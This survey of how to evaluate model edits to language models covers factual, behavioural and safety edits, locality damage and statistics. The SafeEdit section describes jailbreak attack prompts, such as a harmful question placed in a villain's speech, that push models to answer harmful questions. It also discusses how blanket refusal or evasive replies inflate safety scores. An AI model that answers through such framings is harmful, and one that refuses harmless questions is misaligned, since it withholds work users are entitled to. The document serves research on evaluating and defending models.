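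A question about a counterfactual edit may have no right answer. Suppose an edit places Milan in Japan, but the model also encodes that Milan is in Lombardy and that Lombardy is in Italy. These three claims cannot all be true, but logic does not determine whether Milan is no longer in Lombardy or Lombardy is also in Japan. Philosophers call this the problem of belief revision, and Hase and co-authors (2024) argue that model editing has the same problem.

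Slocum and colleagues deal with this by describing the imagined world in advance. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the description can specify whether the length of a year changes or something else keeps it the same. The tester then has an answer key, but only for the consequences someone thought to write down.

CounterFact edits come without such a description, so they leave some consequences undetermined. An evaluation should not score these consequences individually, but it should check that the model's answers are consistent with each other. Placing both Milan and Lombardy in Japan is odd but consistent, while a model that places Milan in Japan and in Lombardy, and Lombardy in Italy, contradicts itself.

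When challenged, a model should defend a correction against bad arguments but abandon a deliberately false fact if given a good argument against it. Abandoning the false fact is a failure only if the edit was supposed to survive such arguments. The tester should also run the same debates on true facts that the unedited model knows. If the unedited model abandons 20% of those facts and the edited model abandons 25% of its edits, the edits are almost as resistant to challenge as the model's ordinary knowledge.

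## Measuring edits to behaviour

An edit can also change how a model writes: its tone, its opinions, how often it produces toxic text, what it refuses to do, or what kind of person it sounds like. Unlike a factual edit, an edit that should make a model positive about jazz has no target text to match. If $A$ is the set of texts that show the wanted behaviour, and $D$ is the range of prompts on which it should appear, success is a rate:

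$$R = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{y \in A} p(y \mid x)\right].$$

A tester estimates $R$ by sampling outputs and counting. As with factual edits, the unedited model's rate is the baseline.

### Sentiment scored by likelihood

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConvSent, an early test of this kind. Each edit is an instruction such as "Topic: jazz Sentiment: positive". Most of the 15,989 topics are names from zsRE, and the rest are phrases such as "ghost hunting". For every topic, a 3-billion-parameter version of the chatbot BlenderBot generated ten positive and ten negative replies, and a sentiment classifier then corrected the labels. An edit's scope covers prompts for the model's view of the topic, but not prompts about other topics.

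The edited model, BlenderBot-90M, has an encoder that processes the prompt and a separate decoder that generates the reply, unlike GPT-style models, which use a single decoder for both. Because BlenderBot's decoder is autoregressive, the same scoring rule works for GPT-style models, but the results may not hold for them.

The score does not use any text that the edited model writes. It uses the probabilities the model gives to the stored replies:

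$$\mathrm{ES} = \sigma(l_e^{+} - l_e^{-}) \cdot \min\left(1,\; e^{\,l_e^{+} - l_{\text{base}}^{+}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $l_e^{+}$ and $l_e^{-}$ are the edited model's average log probabilities per token on replies with the right and wrong sentiment, and $l_{\text{base}}^{+}$ is the unedited model's average on the right ones. The second factor lowers the score if the edit made sensible replies on the topic less likely. A model with no preference between the two sentiments scores 0.5.

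The paper's own editor, SERAC, scored 0.991, while MEND scored 0.494 and ENN 0.502. SERAC is a memory-based editor, like GRACE and WISE. A classifier decides whether a new prompt falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, a second small model writes the reply with the edit instruction in its input, and otherwise the original model answers. This explains why SERAC's outputs on other topics did not change.

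Mitchell and colleagues describe the score as very roughly the likelihood of an on-topic reply with the right sentiment, but the two can differ greatly. Suppose the edited model makes each token of a positive reply $e$ (about 2.7) times as probable as each token of a negative one. It scores only 0.73, although a positive reply of 20 tokens is about 485 million times as probable as a negative one of the same length. A score of 0.991 requires a ratio of about 110 per token. SERAC's training directly lowers the probability of replies with the wrong sentiment, so part of its score may reflect how far the training lowered that probability.

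The paper also prints ten replies about vaccines sampled before an edit towards positive sentiment and ten sampled after it. Seven of the original replies are clearly negative, and all ten of the later ones contain something favourable. But five of the later replies use the word "positive", and one expresses uncertainty about what the user means by "positive", although the question does not contain that word. The word probably came from the edit instruction. The likelihood score cannot detect this flaw because it is not computed on newly generated replies.

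In *Editing Personality For Large Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a likelihood score of the same kind on GPT-style models and then checked it against generated text. Their edits should make a model's opinion on a topic express extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism. A classifier judged which of the three traits each generated opinion showed. The results for Llama-2-7b-chat on 200 test topics were:

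| Editor | Likelihood score (out of 100) | Generated opinions with the right trait |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 51.7 | No fluent text to score |
| MEND | 48.6 | 29.8% |
| IKE | 45.8 | 72.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 35.3 | 68.5% |

The editor with the highest likelihood score could not write fluent text, and the two editors with the lowest scores produced the right trait most often. MEND's 29.8% is no better than random guessing among three traits, even though Mao and colleagues first removed its incoherent outputs. They conclude that likelihood scores are unreliable for this task.

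### Refusing harmful requests

*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2024) introduces SafeEdit, a benchmark that scores the text a model writes. The researchers used GPT-4 to write 60 harmful questions in each of nine categories, such as illegal activities and privacy. They also collected 48 attack prompts designed to get the model to answer anyway, for example by putting the question into a villain's speech. The test set pairs each of 90 questions with each of 15 attack prompts, for a total of 1,350 inputs.

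For most editors, each edit uses one of these inputs together with a safe reply. The edited model then answers the same input, the question without the attack prompt, and versions with a different question, a different attack prompt, or both. A classifier labels each reply as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues trained it on human labels, and it was right on about 97% of held-out replies.

Both edited models, LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-v0.1, are GPT-style. DINM is the researchers' own editor. It finds the layer where the model's internal states differ most between a safe and an unsafe reply, and trains part of that layer for ten steps. It also adds a sentence to the end of every query, telling the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable. The shares of safe replies were as follows:

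| Model and editor | Same input as the edit | Question alone | New question and new attack prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, no edit | 44.4% | 84.3% | 21.2% |
| LLaMA2, no edit, with DINM's added sentence | 62.7% | 89.0% | 55.3% |
| LLaMA2, FT-L | 97.7% | 89.7% | 38.8% |
| LLaMA2, MEND | 92.9% | 87.1% | 30.9% |
| LLaMA2, DINM | 96.0% | 95.6% | 77.5% |
| Mistral, no edit | 41.3% | 50.0% | 48.7% |
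| Mistral, no edit, with DINM's added sentence | 60.9% | 86.7% | 74.8% |
| Mistral, FT-L | 69.9% | 54.4% | 51.8% |
| Mistral, MEND | 88.7% | 70.7% | 56.4% |
| Mistral, DINM | 95.4% | 99.2% | 93.6% |

On LLaMA2, FT-L did slightly better than DINM on the input used for the edit, but gave half as many safe replies when both the question and the attack prompt were new. With FT-L, 96.5% of replies were safe when a new question was put in the same attack prompt, but only 47.5% when the same question was put in a new attack prompt. The edit had apparently taught the model to refuse after that particular attack prompt, whatever the question.

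The rows with the added sentence help separate its effect from that of DINM's edit. On new questions and attack prompts, DINM scores 56 points higher than the plain unedited model on LLaMA2. The sentence alone adds 34 of those points, which leaves 22 for the edit. On Mistral, the sentence adds 26 of 45 points. The split depends on which change is made first, and the edit without the sentence reaches 52.2% on LLaMA2 and 60.6% on Mistral. In either order, comparing DINM with an unedited model that lacks the sentence overstates what the change to the weights achieved.

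### Setting up the comparison

Before writing prompts, the tester has to define the behaviour and its scope. The definition should be precise enough for two people to label most outputs the same way. "Positive about jazz" could mean that the reply recommends jazz, praises it or merely avoids criticism, and the measured rate of the behaviour depends on which definition is used.

The intended scope of an edit can determine whether a result counts as success or damage. In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) edited moral behaviour in 1,001 scenarios from existing datasets, using open GPT-style models that mostly have 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one scenario, a student discusses a group project, and an edit can make the model either credit teammates or exaggerate its own part. The paper includes locality in its definition of the task, but it also reports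 that one edit can shift a model's moral choices across many other scenarios, and presents this as a further use of editing. Someone who wants a more ethical model might welcome the shift, but it is a locality failure under the paper's definition.

Prompts inside the scope should include open questions. For the group project, the benchmark has a multiple-choice version, where the model only has to pick the letter of one of two written actions, and an open version, "How would you behave when discussing group project contributions?" As with facts, the most useful prompts outside the scope are close to it. For an edit about jazz, these are questions about blues and classical music. For an edit that increases refusals, they are harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a frozen computer process.

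The edited and unedited models then answer the same prompts with the same system prompt, temperature and length limit. If an editor adds an instruction to every query, the unedited model should also get that instruction in at least one extra run. Sampling several outputs per prompt shows behaviour that greedy decoding would miss. Suppose a model insults the user in 5% of its replies to a prompt. Its greedy reply may be polite, but 20 samples have a 64% chance of including at least one insult. Huang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which makes their results easy to reproduce but cannot reveal such rare replies.

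Scoring should be blind, whether by a person or an LLM judge, so that expectations about which replies will show the behaviour don't influence the scores. The tester shuffles both models' outputs together and removes anything that identifies the source. An LLM judge or classifier also needs to be checked against human labels, as for short answers.

Evaluations should report the difference between the original and edited models, both inside and outside the edit's intended scope. In a hypothetical example, an edit raises the share of positive replies about jazz from 55% to 90%, and about other music from 52% to 60%. The edit worked on jazz, but it also made replies about other music slightly more positive. Reporting only the 90% would leave out both the original rate for jazz and the effect on other music.

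### Counting prompts instead of outputs

With one output for each of $n$ independent prompts, an observed rate $r$ has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}.$$

For 500 prompts and a rate of 0.60, the standard error is 0.022. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.3 percentage points, to each side of the rate.

Five hundred outputs from 50 prompts, ten from each, contain less information. Some prompts bring out the behaviour nearly every time and others hardly ever, so outputs from the same prompt tend to agree. If $m$ is the number of outputs per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between two outputs from the same prompt, the standard error becomes

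$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{nm}\,\bigl(1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the standard error rises from 0.022 to 0.051 and the margin of error from 4.3 points to about 10. The 500 outputs give about as much precision as 91 independent ones. The ten replies about vaccines are an extreme case because they all answer one question, so they are good evidence about that question but almost none about other topics.

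The tester does not need to know $\rho$ to compute a correct interval. For each prompt $i$, let $d_i$ be the edited model's rate minus the unedited model's rate. With $\bar{d}$ as the average over all $n$ prompts,

$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar{d}) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar{d})^2}.$$

$n$ is the number of prompts, regardless of how many outputs each prompt has. Taking the difference within each prompt also removes variation that both models share, such as some topics attracting more negative replies than others.

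For a fixed number of outputs, more prompts usually give a narrower interval than more samples per prompt. However, repeated samples are needed to show how the rate varies between prompts. An average rate of 0.60 could mean that every prompt produces the behaviour six times in ten, or that 60% of prompts always produce it and the rest never do. In the second case, the edit has probably missed part of its scope.

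Different prompts can be correlated too, if they share a template. SafeEdit's 1,350 inputs contain only 90 questions and 15 attack prompts. The unedited LLaMA2's rate of 44.4% would have a margin of error of about 2.7 points if all 1,350 inputs were independent, and about 25 points if the result depended only on the attack prompt. The actual margin is somewhere between these, and a tester can estimate it with a bootstrap, by repeatedly resampling whole questions and whole attack prompts and recalculating the rate each time.

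Intervals of 1.96 standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values are approximately normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such intervals with fewer than a few hundred datapoints. Most of the datasets Huang and colleagues used have 100 scenarios each, so the warning applies to them. If an edited model chose the intended action in all 100, the formula would give a standard error of zero, as if no failure were possible. An exact binomial interval would run from 96.4% to 100%.

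These intervals describe one edit. To compare two editors, the tester also needs several edits from each, on different topics, because an editor may handle jazz well and vaccines badly. Outputs then cluster by edit as well as by prompt, and even 500 prompts on one topic don't show how an editor performs on others.

### Short, evasive and repetitive answers

An edited model can show the wanted behaviour in a reply that is otherwise poor. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest measurements of short answers. Its benchmark covers 2,178 documented stances of 261 US public figures, and each edit reverses one stance. The edits change what a model reports about a person, not the model's own opinion, but the answers are open-ended. An unedited model usually supports its answer with speeches, votes or other evidence.

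An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, gives 0 points if the reply does not clearly state the new stance, 1 if it states the stance without consistent evidence, and 2 if the evidence supports it. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a GPT-style model, include:

| Editor | Direct question (0 to 2) | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after discussing evidence | Original stance kept on the person's other issues (0 to 2) |
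|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.0% | 1.7% | 1.73 |
| FT-M | 1.00 | 81.7% | 9.1% | 0.16 |
| ROME | 0.99 | 94.5% | 33.0% | 0.08 |
| ROME, with evidence in the target | 1.64 | 81.0% | 73.1% | 0.29 |

ROME looks nearly perfect when tested only with multiple choice. When the model has to discuss the evidence before choosing, only a third of its replies give the new stance with consistent reasoning. In one example, the edit was meant to make the model describe Kamala Harris as a supporter of an absolute right to gun ownership. The edited Llama's reply was a single sentence stating this. After the same kind of edit, Mistral-7B-Instruct's reply included the claim but called it misleading and described her work for gun control. A classifier that checked only the first sentence for the new stance would pass both replies.

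The answers are short partly because the edit target was a single sentence without evidence. Cao and colleagues therefore prompted the edited model for supporting evidence, added this to the target and edited again, which raised the score to 1.64. Much of the evidence was fabricated, so a reply can score high on this scale without being accurate. An average near 1 is also ambiguous, because it could come from bare statements in every reply or from equal numbers of full successes and failures. Reporting the share of replies in each category, along with their length, distinguishes these cases.

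The last column shows how far the edits spread. After a ROME edit, the average was 0.08, so at most 8% of answers about the same person's views on other issues still clearly gave the original stance. Shorter answers cannot explain this drop, because a correct stance without evidence would still have earned 1 point.

Evasion is the easiest way to score well on safety, since a model that refused every request would get 100% on all of SafeEdit's safety measures. Wang and colleagues found a mild form of this in Mistral after DINM edits. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, the model typically apologised and wrote that it had no opinions or biases. Evaluators can detect this by measuring the share of harmless questions the model answers. For edits to tone, they should separately label whether each reply takes a position, since an edit can reduce negative replies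 about vaccines just by making the model noncommittal.

Ordinary safety training can have the same problem. In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues trained Mistral with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The trained model gave safe replies to 91.9% of new questions with new attack prompts, close to DINM's 94.5%. But its score on trivia questions fell from 51.2 to 6.1, while the model edited with DINM scored 42.9. The trivia score does not separate refusals from wrong answers, so a tester would have to read the outputs to find out how much of the drop came from refusals.

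A repetitive reply can also be scored as good behaviour. Mistral edited with DINM responded to a prompt about selling stolen art by writing the same sentence about the law three times, and the reply counted as safe. The entropy-based fluency score detects such repetition, and on LLaMA2 it fell from 6.66 to 5.28 bits after DINM edits. It does not detect a stock reply that the model gives to many different prompts, because each copy can be fluent. Testers can find these replies by comparing outputs across prompts and counting near-duplicates.

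Wang and colleagues treated empty replies to attack prompts as neutral. Suppose that 60 of 100 replies are safe, 20 are unsafe and 20 are empty. The safe rate is 60% if empty replies count as failures, 75% if the tester leaves them out and 80% if they count as safe. An edit that makes the model give more empty replies could therefore look like an improvement unless the tester reports them separately.

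## Finding damage in the rest of the model's writing

After a safety edit, Mistral output an apology instead of naming the seat of the International Criminal Court. An edit to a single fact can also damage text outside its scope, whether or not that text is closely related to the fact. Testers therefore need prompts that range from those about other people for whom the old answer is correct to ordinary web text.

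### Neighbours of the edited fact

For the edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the neighbourhood test that Meng and colleagues built into CounterFact uses other native speakers of French, such as Montesquieu. With $y^{\circ}$ as the old answer, $y'$ as the new one and $x_n$ as a prompt about a neighbour, the score is

$$\mathrm{NS} = \mathbb{E}_{x_n}\left[\mathbb{1}\{p_{\theta_e}(y^{\circ} \mid x_n) > p_{\theta_e}(y' \mid x_n)\}\right].$$

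This test is efficacy with the inequality reversed, so it also ignores every answer except the two it compares. Suppose that, after "The native language of Montesquieu is", the unedited model gives "French" a probability of 0.60 and "English" 0.02. After the edit, "French" has 0.10, "English" 0.05 and "Latin" 0.50. Greedy decoding now produces "Latin", but the prompt counts as undamaged because "French" is still more probable than "English".

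The opposite error is also possible. If the probability of "French" falls from 0.03 to 0.02 and that of "English" rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the test shows damage, even though the model's most probable answer may be a third word that has not changed.

### Stating the edit before the prompt

Neighbourhood prompts are easy for ROME because they never mention the edited subject, and much of ROME's effect appears only when the subject is in the text. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) therefore introduce a new test, CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is".

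An example from GPT-2 Medium led them to this design. After a ROME edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, mentioning the Louvre made the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome" as well. It also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican", which a comparison of "Paris" with "Rome" cannot detect. The neighbourhood scores on two larger models were:

| Editor | GPT-2 XL, plain prompt | GPT-2 XL, edit stated first | GPT-J, plain prompt | GPT-J, edit stated first |
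|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| FT-L | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The first row matters because the added sentence puts the new answer into the prompt, and models tend to repeat recent words. On GPT-J, the added sentence alone lowers the unedited model's score by 20 points. ROME loses 46 points and MEMIT 42, so more than half of their losses come from the edits. FT-L loses only 25 and moves from last or joint last place among the editors to first. It is also worse than the other two at making edits carry over to paraphrases, so part of its advantage may come from weaker edits.

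Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measure the KL divergence between the next-token distributions of the unedited and edited models, to catch changes to words like "Vatican". On GPT-J, stating the edit before the prompt multiplied this divergence by about 5 for ROME, 11 for MEMIT and 1.6 for FT-L.

The published divergences are implausibly small, so their ratios are more useful than the values themselves. ROME's divergence on the harder prompts is $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$. By Pinsker's inequality, a token's probability can change by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which here would be 0.003 on average. But ROME moved the average gap between the probabilities of the right answer and the new one from 0.11 to −0.12, which requires much larger changes. The software probably averaged over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens instead of summing, in which case the true divergence is about 0.9.

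### Measuring change without an answer key

Many locality scores compare the edited model with a dataset's answer key instead of with the unedited model. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) raises three objections. The unedited model may never have given the listed answer, or may have given it in other words. Scores based on likelihood can reward wording that is predictable regardless of the question, such as "Institute of Technology" after "Massachusetts". Finally, a pass or fail on each prompt doesn't show how much the output changed.

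To see how common these problems are, they tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any edit on 2,000 locality questions from zsRE. According to an LLM judge, only 33% of its answers agreed with the dataset. Teacher-forced token match was 40.6% on the questions where they agreed and 37.6% on the rest, so the score hardly depended on whether the model knew the answer. On CounterFact, the test that compares two probabilities passed the model on 81.2% of the prompts where its own answer disagreed with the dataset.

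Liu and colleagues propose comparing the two models directly, at the first token after the prompt. One measure is the KL divergence. The other, which is easier to interpret, is the overlap between the $k$ most probable tokens before and after the edit:

$$\mathrm{Overlap}_k(x) = \frac{|S_k(x, \theta) \cap S_k(x, \theta_e)|}{k},$$

where $S_k$ is the set of those tokens. With $k = 1$, the average overlap is the share of prompts on which greedy decoding still starts with the same token.

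They made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ten editors. The results for five of them show how far the measures can differ (RLEdit is a learned editor):

| Editor | Edit success | Old answer more probable than new one | Same first token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 89.3% | 100% | 0 |
| WISE | 18.0% | 83.4% | 97.7% | 0.09 |
| MEMIT | 97.4% | 87.7% | 76.8% | 0.43 |
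| AlphaEdit | 95.6% | 87.2% | 71.2% | 0.63 |
| PMET | 99.2% | 83.9% | 61.2% | 1.15 |
| RLEdit | 57.8% | 49.2% | 2.6% | 5.62 |

MEMIT lost 1.6 points on the usual comparison but changed the first token on 23% of the prompts. WISE and PMET look equally harmful on that comparison, although PMET changed the first token 17 times as often as WISE did. WISE's edits mostly failed, so its good overlap score is not a reason to prefer it.

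The researchers also varied a penalty in MEMIT that limits changes to the model's internal states on unrelated text. Weakening it by a factor of 10,000 lowered the two-answer score by only 2.6 points, but lowered the first-token overlap by 21. This shows that overlap is more sensitive, but not that the extra changes are harmful, because weakening a penalty on change will almost inevitably affect a measure of change.

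Some of the changes may be harmless differences in style. On zsRE, MEMIT left the first token unchanged on only 44% of prompts, yet the share of answers that exactly matched the dataset rose from 0.2% to 5.2%. The edit targets were bare answers, so the edits probably taught the model to drop openings such as "The". Shortening "The answer is Paris" to "Paris" changes the first token without changing the fact.

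The measure can also miss damage because it covers only the first token. For a full test, the tester has both models write their answers and asks a judge whether the answers mean the same thing. If the answers are sampled, the tester should also compare two runs of the unedited model, since these will differ too.

### Overproduction of the edit target

Some edited models give the edit target as the answer to questions it cannot possibly answer. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, built the EVOKE benchmark to measure this. For an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, its four tests ask:

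- when Microsoft was founded, which keeps the subject but changes the relation;
- who founded Amazon, which keeps the relation but changes the subject;
- which university the founder of Microsoft attended, which needs the new fact but has a different answer;
- who founded Amazon, straight after a statement that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft.

"Steve Jobs" is the wrong answer every time. The table below shows the average probability GPT-J gave to the edit target. The last column shows how often the target became more probable than the old answer on paraphrases of the edit prompt, where the target is the right answer.

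| Editor | Same subject | Same relation | Multi-hop | Edit stated first | Paraphrase success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 4.6% | 15.5% |
| FT-L | 0.9% | 1.4% | 3.3% | 7.1% | 45.4% |
| MEND | 12.1% | 13.3% | 3.9% | 36.3% | 54.2% |
| ROME | 54.2% | 2.5% | 41.0% | 26.1% | 99.3% |
| MEMIT | 33.5% | 1.0% | 25.8% | 18.3% | 95.2% |

After a ROME edit, sampling would produce the target in answer to roughly half of the other questions about the subject. The right answer was more probable than the target on only 7% of these questions, down from 80% before the edit. (The paper's wording describes this last score backwards, but its formula counts the cases in which the right answer wins.)

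ROME and MEMIT do little harm on questions that share only the edit's relation, the part of EVOKE that corresponds to CounterFact's neighbourhood test. A tester who used only that test would therefore miss most of the two methods' overproduction. Plain fine-tuning fails even on these questions, with an average target probability of 56% on GPT-J.

Zhang and colleagues attribute overproduction to training on a few prompts that all lead to the target, from which the model can learn to write "Steve Jobs" whenever Microsoft comes up. Their experiments with extra training examples support this. Overproduction got worse when they gave MEMIT paraphrases of the edit. It decreased when they added other facts about the same subject, such as the location of Microsoft's headquarters, because these examples include the subject but have a different correct answer. Editing many facts at once hardly helped,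 probably because each fact still had few examples of its own.

Their remedy, Learn the Inference (LTI), first puts the new fact in the unedited model's prompt and records how the model uses it. It then trains the edit to produce similar internal states and outputs. With LTI, ROME's target probability on the multi-hop questions fell from 41% to 11%, still about 40 times the unedited model's. *REACT* (2025) and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) apply the same tests to later editing methods.

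EVOKE measures probabilities, not generated text. To check generated text, a tester can count how often the target appears in the original and edited models' answers to questions like these. If "Steve Jobs" appears in 2 of 200 answers before the edit and 70 after it, the tester can see the problem without a judge. Counting works less well for articles about Microsoft, because they could legitimately mention its new founder.

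### Whether improbable targets make this worse

Edits may cause more overproduction when the target is something the model would rarely have written before the edit. The edit has to raise the target's logits further, and the larger change could more easily affect other prompts. No study cited here tests this directly.

Jeong and colleagues provide the closest evidence. Their fine-tuning method includes a term that keeps the relative probabilities of all non-target tokens stable. They divided 3,000 CounterFact edits into four equal groups by the target's probability before the edit. Adding the term improved locality by 45.7 percentage points in the group with the least probable targets and by 33.3 in the group with the most probable ones. On zsRE, the difference between the groups was close to zero.

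The CounterFact result suggests that rare targets cause more collateral change when nothing restrains the editor. But the result measures how much a remedy helps, and locality can fail even when the target doesn't appear. The researchers also trained all 3,000 edits into one model, so damage near one fact may come from an edit to another.

A direct test would edit one subject toward several targets of the same type but different pre-edit surprisal, starting from a fresh copy of the model each time. It would then compare how much each edit increases its target's frequency in answers to questions where that target is wrong. All the edits should reach the same probability on the edit prompt, because otherwise a weak edit to a rare target could look harmless.

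### Texts about people

Editing can also do more damage for some groups of people than for others, which a single locality score does not show. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) edited biographical facts in GPT-J with constrained fine-tuning, MEND and MEMIT. Their dataset, SEESAW-CF, has 3,516 cases and covers field of work, citizenship, native language, place of birth and gender.

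In one test, the researchers edit a person's native language from Dutch to English. They then ask about other people whose native language is English, such as Barack Obama, and measure whether the model's preference for English over Dutch has weakened. Unlike CounterFact's neighbours, which share the old answer, these people share the new one. A model that produced "English" too often would therefore score better, so any loss of confidence must have another cause.

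According to the paper's abstract, edited models became less confident about Asian, African and South American subjects. The detailed results are more mixed. After citizenship edits with MEND, confidence fell more for Black, East Asian and Latine people than for white people. But for language and place of birth, people from North America and Europe were most affected. Fine-tuning reduced confidence for every racial group on these two properties, and there was little effect by gender.

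Another test measures whether editing a person's gender changes the model's answer about their field of work, which it should not. Before any edit, GPT-J ranked the right field of work first in 23.7% of cases. After the gender edits, this fell to 16.5% with fine-tuning, 7.2% with MEMIT and 1.8% with MEND.

The researchers also had the models write up to 100 tokens about each person. Three volunteers compared 252 pairs of texts from before and after MEMIT edits, looking for seven flaws. They scored a pair 1 if the flaw was more present after the edit, −1 if it was more present before, and 0 otherwise. GPT-3.5 rated all 59,520 pairs from the study. The average scores for MEMIT on five of the flaws were:

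| Flaw | People, all edits | People, gender edits | People, citizenship edits | GPT-3.5, all edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 0.160 | 0.509 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Xenophobia | 0.057 | −0.009 | 0.172 | 0.192 |
| Injected religion | 0.036 | −0.005 | 0.081 | −0.040 |
| Racism | 0.019 | −0.014 | 0.059 | 0.005 |
| Classism | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.051 | −0.060 |

Some of the changes are extreme. After an edit to the physicist Arthur Leonard Schawlow's gender, the model called him "a female cat". After an edit that made Michel Chasles stateless, it described him as a legal concept that emerged after the Holocaust.

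These results show that factual edits can make text about people worse, but they don't show how much of the bias the edits added. Most gender edits changed the subject from a man to a woman, so the comparison is between text about a man and text about a woman. If GPT-J already wrote more sexist text about women, sexism would rise even after a perfect edit. Halevy and colleagues could have separated existing bias from added bias by giving the unedited model the new gender in the prompt and rating that text too.

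The ratings also have weaknesses. The volunteers knew which text came first and what the edit was. They agreed on at least 79% of ratings for every flaw except Anglocentrism, but raters often agree by chance when most scores are 0. Two raters who each chose 0 at random 90% of the time, and split the rest evenly, would agree on about 82%. GPT-3.5's ratings differed from the volunteers' on whether religion and classism had increased or decreased. It rated a wider mix of edits, which could explain part of the difference, but its ratings alone are weak evidence.

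### What an average perplexity hides

The easiest check for damage on text unrelated to the edit is perplexity on held-out text, which the Wikitext test uses to calculate drawdown. It uses every token and needs no reference answers. A large rise is a clear warning, but a small one is harder to interpret because the average can hide several kinds of damage.

Perplexity can barely change when an edit damages only a few words. Take a text of 10,000 tokens with an average surprisal of 3 nats, which is a perplexity of 20.1. If an edit adds 5 nats to the surprisal of each of 20 names, each name becomes about 150 times less probable. The average surprisal rises by only 0.01 nats, and the perplexity becomes 20.3.

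Gains on one kind of text can also cancel losses on another. Suppose half the tokens are from encyclopaedia articles and half from conversations. If surprisal falls by 0.2 nats per token on the articles and rises by 0.2 on the conversations, overall perplexity stays the same, even though perplexity on the conversations is 22% higher.

Perplexity on human-written text also uses teacher forcing, so it can miss a tendency to generate repetitive text. To detect these problems, testers should report the change in perplexity for each type of text, list the passages where it increased most, and have the model write some passages itself.

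The tester can also sample passages from the unedited model and score them with both models. KL divergence is an average over the unedited model's outputs, so the average increase in a passage's total surprisal after the edit estimates the divergence per passage. If passages of 100 tokens have an average total surprisal of 230 before the edit and 240 after it, the divergence is about 10 per passage, or 0.1 per token. This estimate can miss rare failures. If the edited model writes nonsense in 5% of passages and is otherwise unchanged, the divergence is only about 0.05 per passage.

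### General ability after many edits

Unlike perplexity, benchmarks test whether the model can still solve problems. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, applied edits in sequence to Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and other models, then tested general knowledge, arithmetic, reasoning and reading. With most editors, scores stayed roughly the same when there were fewer than 20 edits. Beyond that, scores fell quickly with some editors, while PMET preserved them for hundreds of edits. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models answered every input with an empty string or random characters. The researchers call this the muting effect and concluded that most editors suit only a few dozen updates.

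Their safety results show how benchmark scores can be misleading. Many models scored better on safety after 100 edits, which Li and colleagues attribute to the disruption of the model's knowledge. One of the two safety tests, ToxiGen, asks the model to sort statements into two classes, so guessing gets about half of them right. A model that starts below 50% can therefore score higher if the edits damage it so much that it is only guessing. Scores near chance are also poor evidence of stability. The smaller Pythia models' general knowledge scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so edits had little room to lower them.

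By 2026, some editors could make thousands of edits without this loss. Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and averaged scores on five benchmarks, covering arithmetic, general knowledge, question answering, sentiment and translation. Locality here is the share of predictions on neighbouring facts that the edits left unchanged. UltraEdit is an editor built for long sequences of edits, and LocFT-BF is a fine-tuning method that, like KLOD, trains on all the edits together.

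| Editor | Token match on edit prompts | Locality | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 100% | 62.1 |
| ROME | 15.4% | 1.0% | 17.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 15.8% | 25.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8% | 1.9% | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 35.9% | 6.4% | 60.8 |
| KLOD | 99.7% | 44.8% | 60.8 |

UltraEdit kept 98% of the model's benchmark score but changed about 94% of its predictions on neighbouring facts. A developer who checked only the benchmarks would have seen almost no damage. KLOD did much better but still changed more than half of these predictions.

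The harm also depends on which dataset the edits come from. LocFT-BF's benchmark average was still 62.1 after 3,000 zsRE edits, but it was 41.9 after 3,000 CounterFact edits. CounterFact's targets are false and mostly less probable, but the datasets also differ in format, so the cause is unclear.

Whether edits are made all at once or in batches may also matter. After Liu and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 2,000 edits at once, the model kept the same first token on 71% of neighbouring prompts. Jeong and colleagues used it to make 3,000 edits in batches of 100, and only 16% of predictions stayed the same. The two studies used the same model and dataset but not exactly the same measure, so only the size of the gap is informative.

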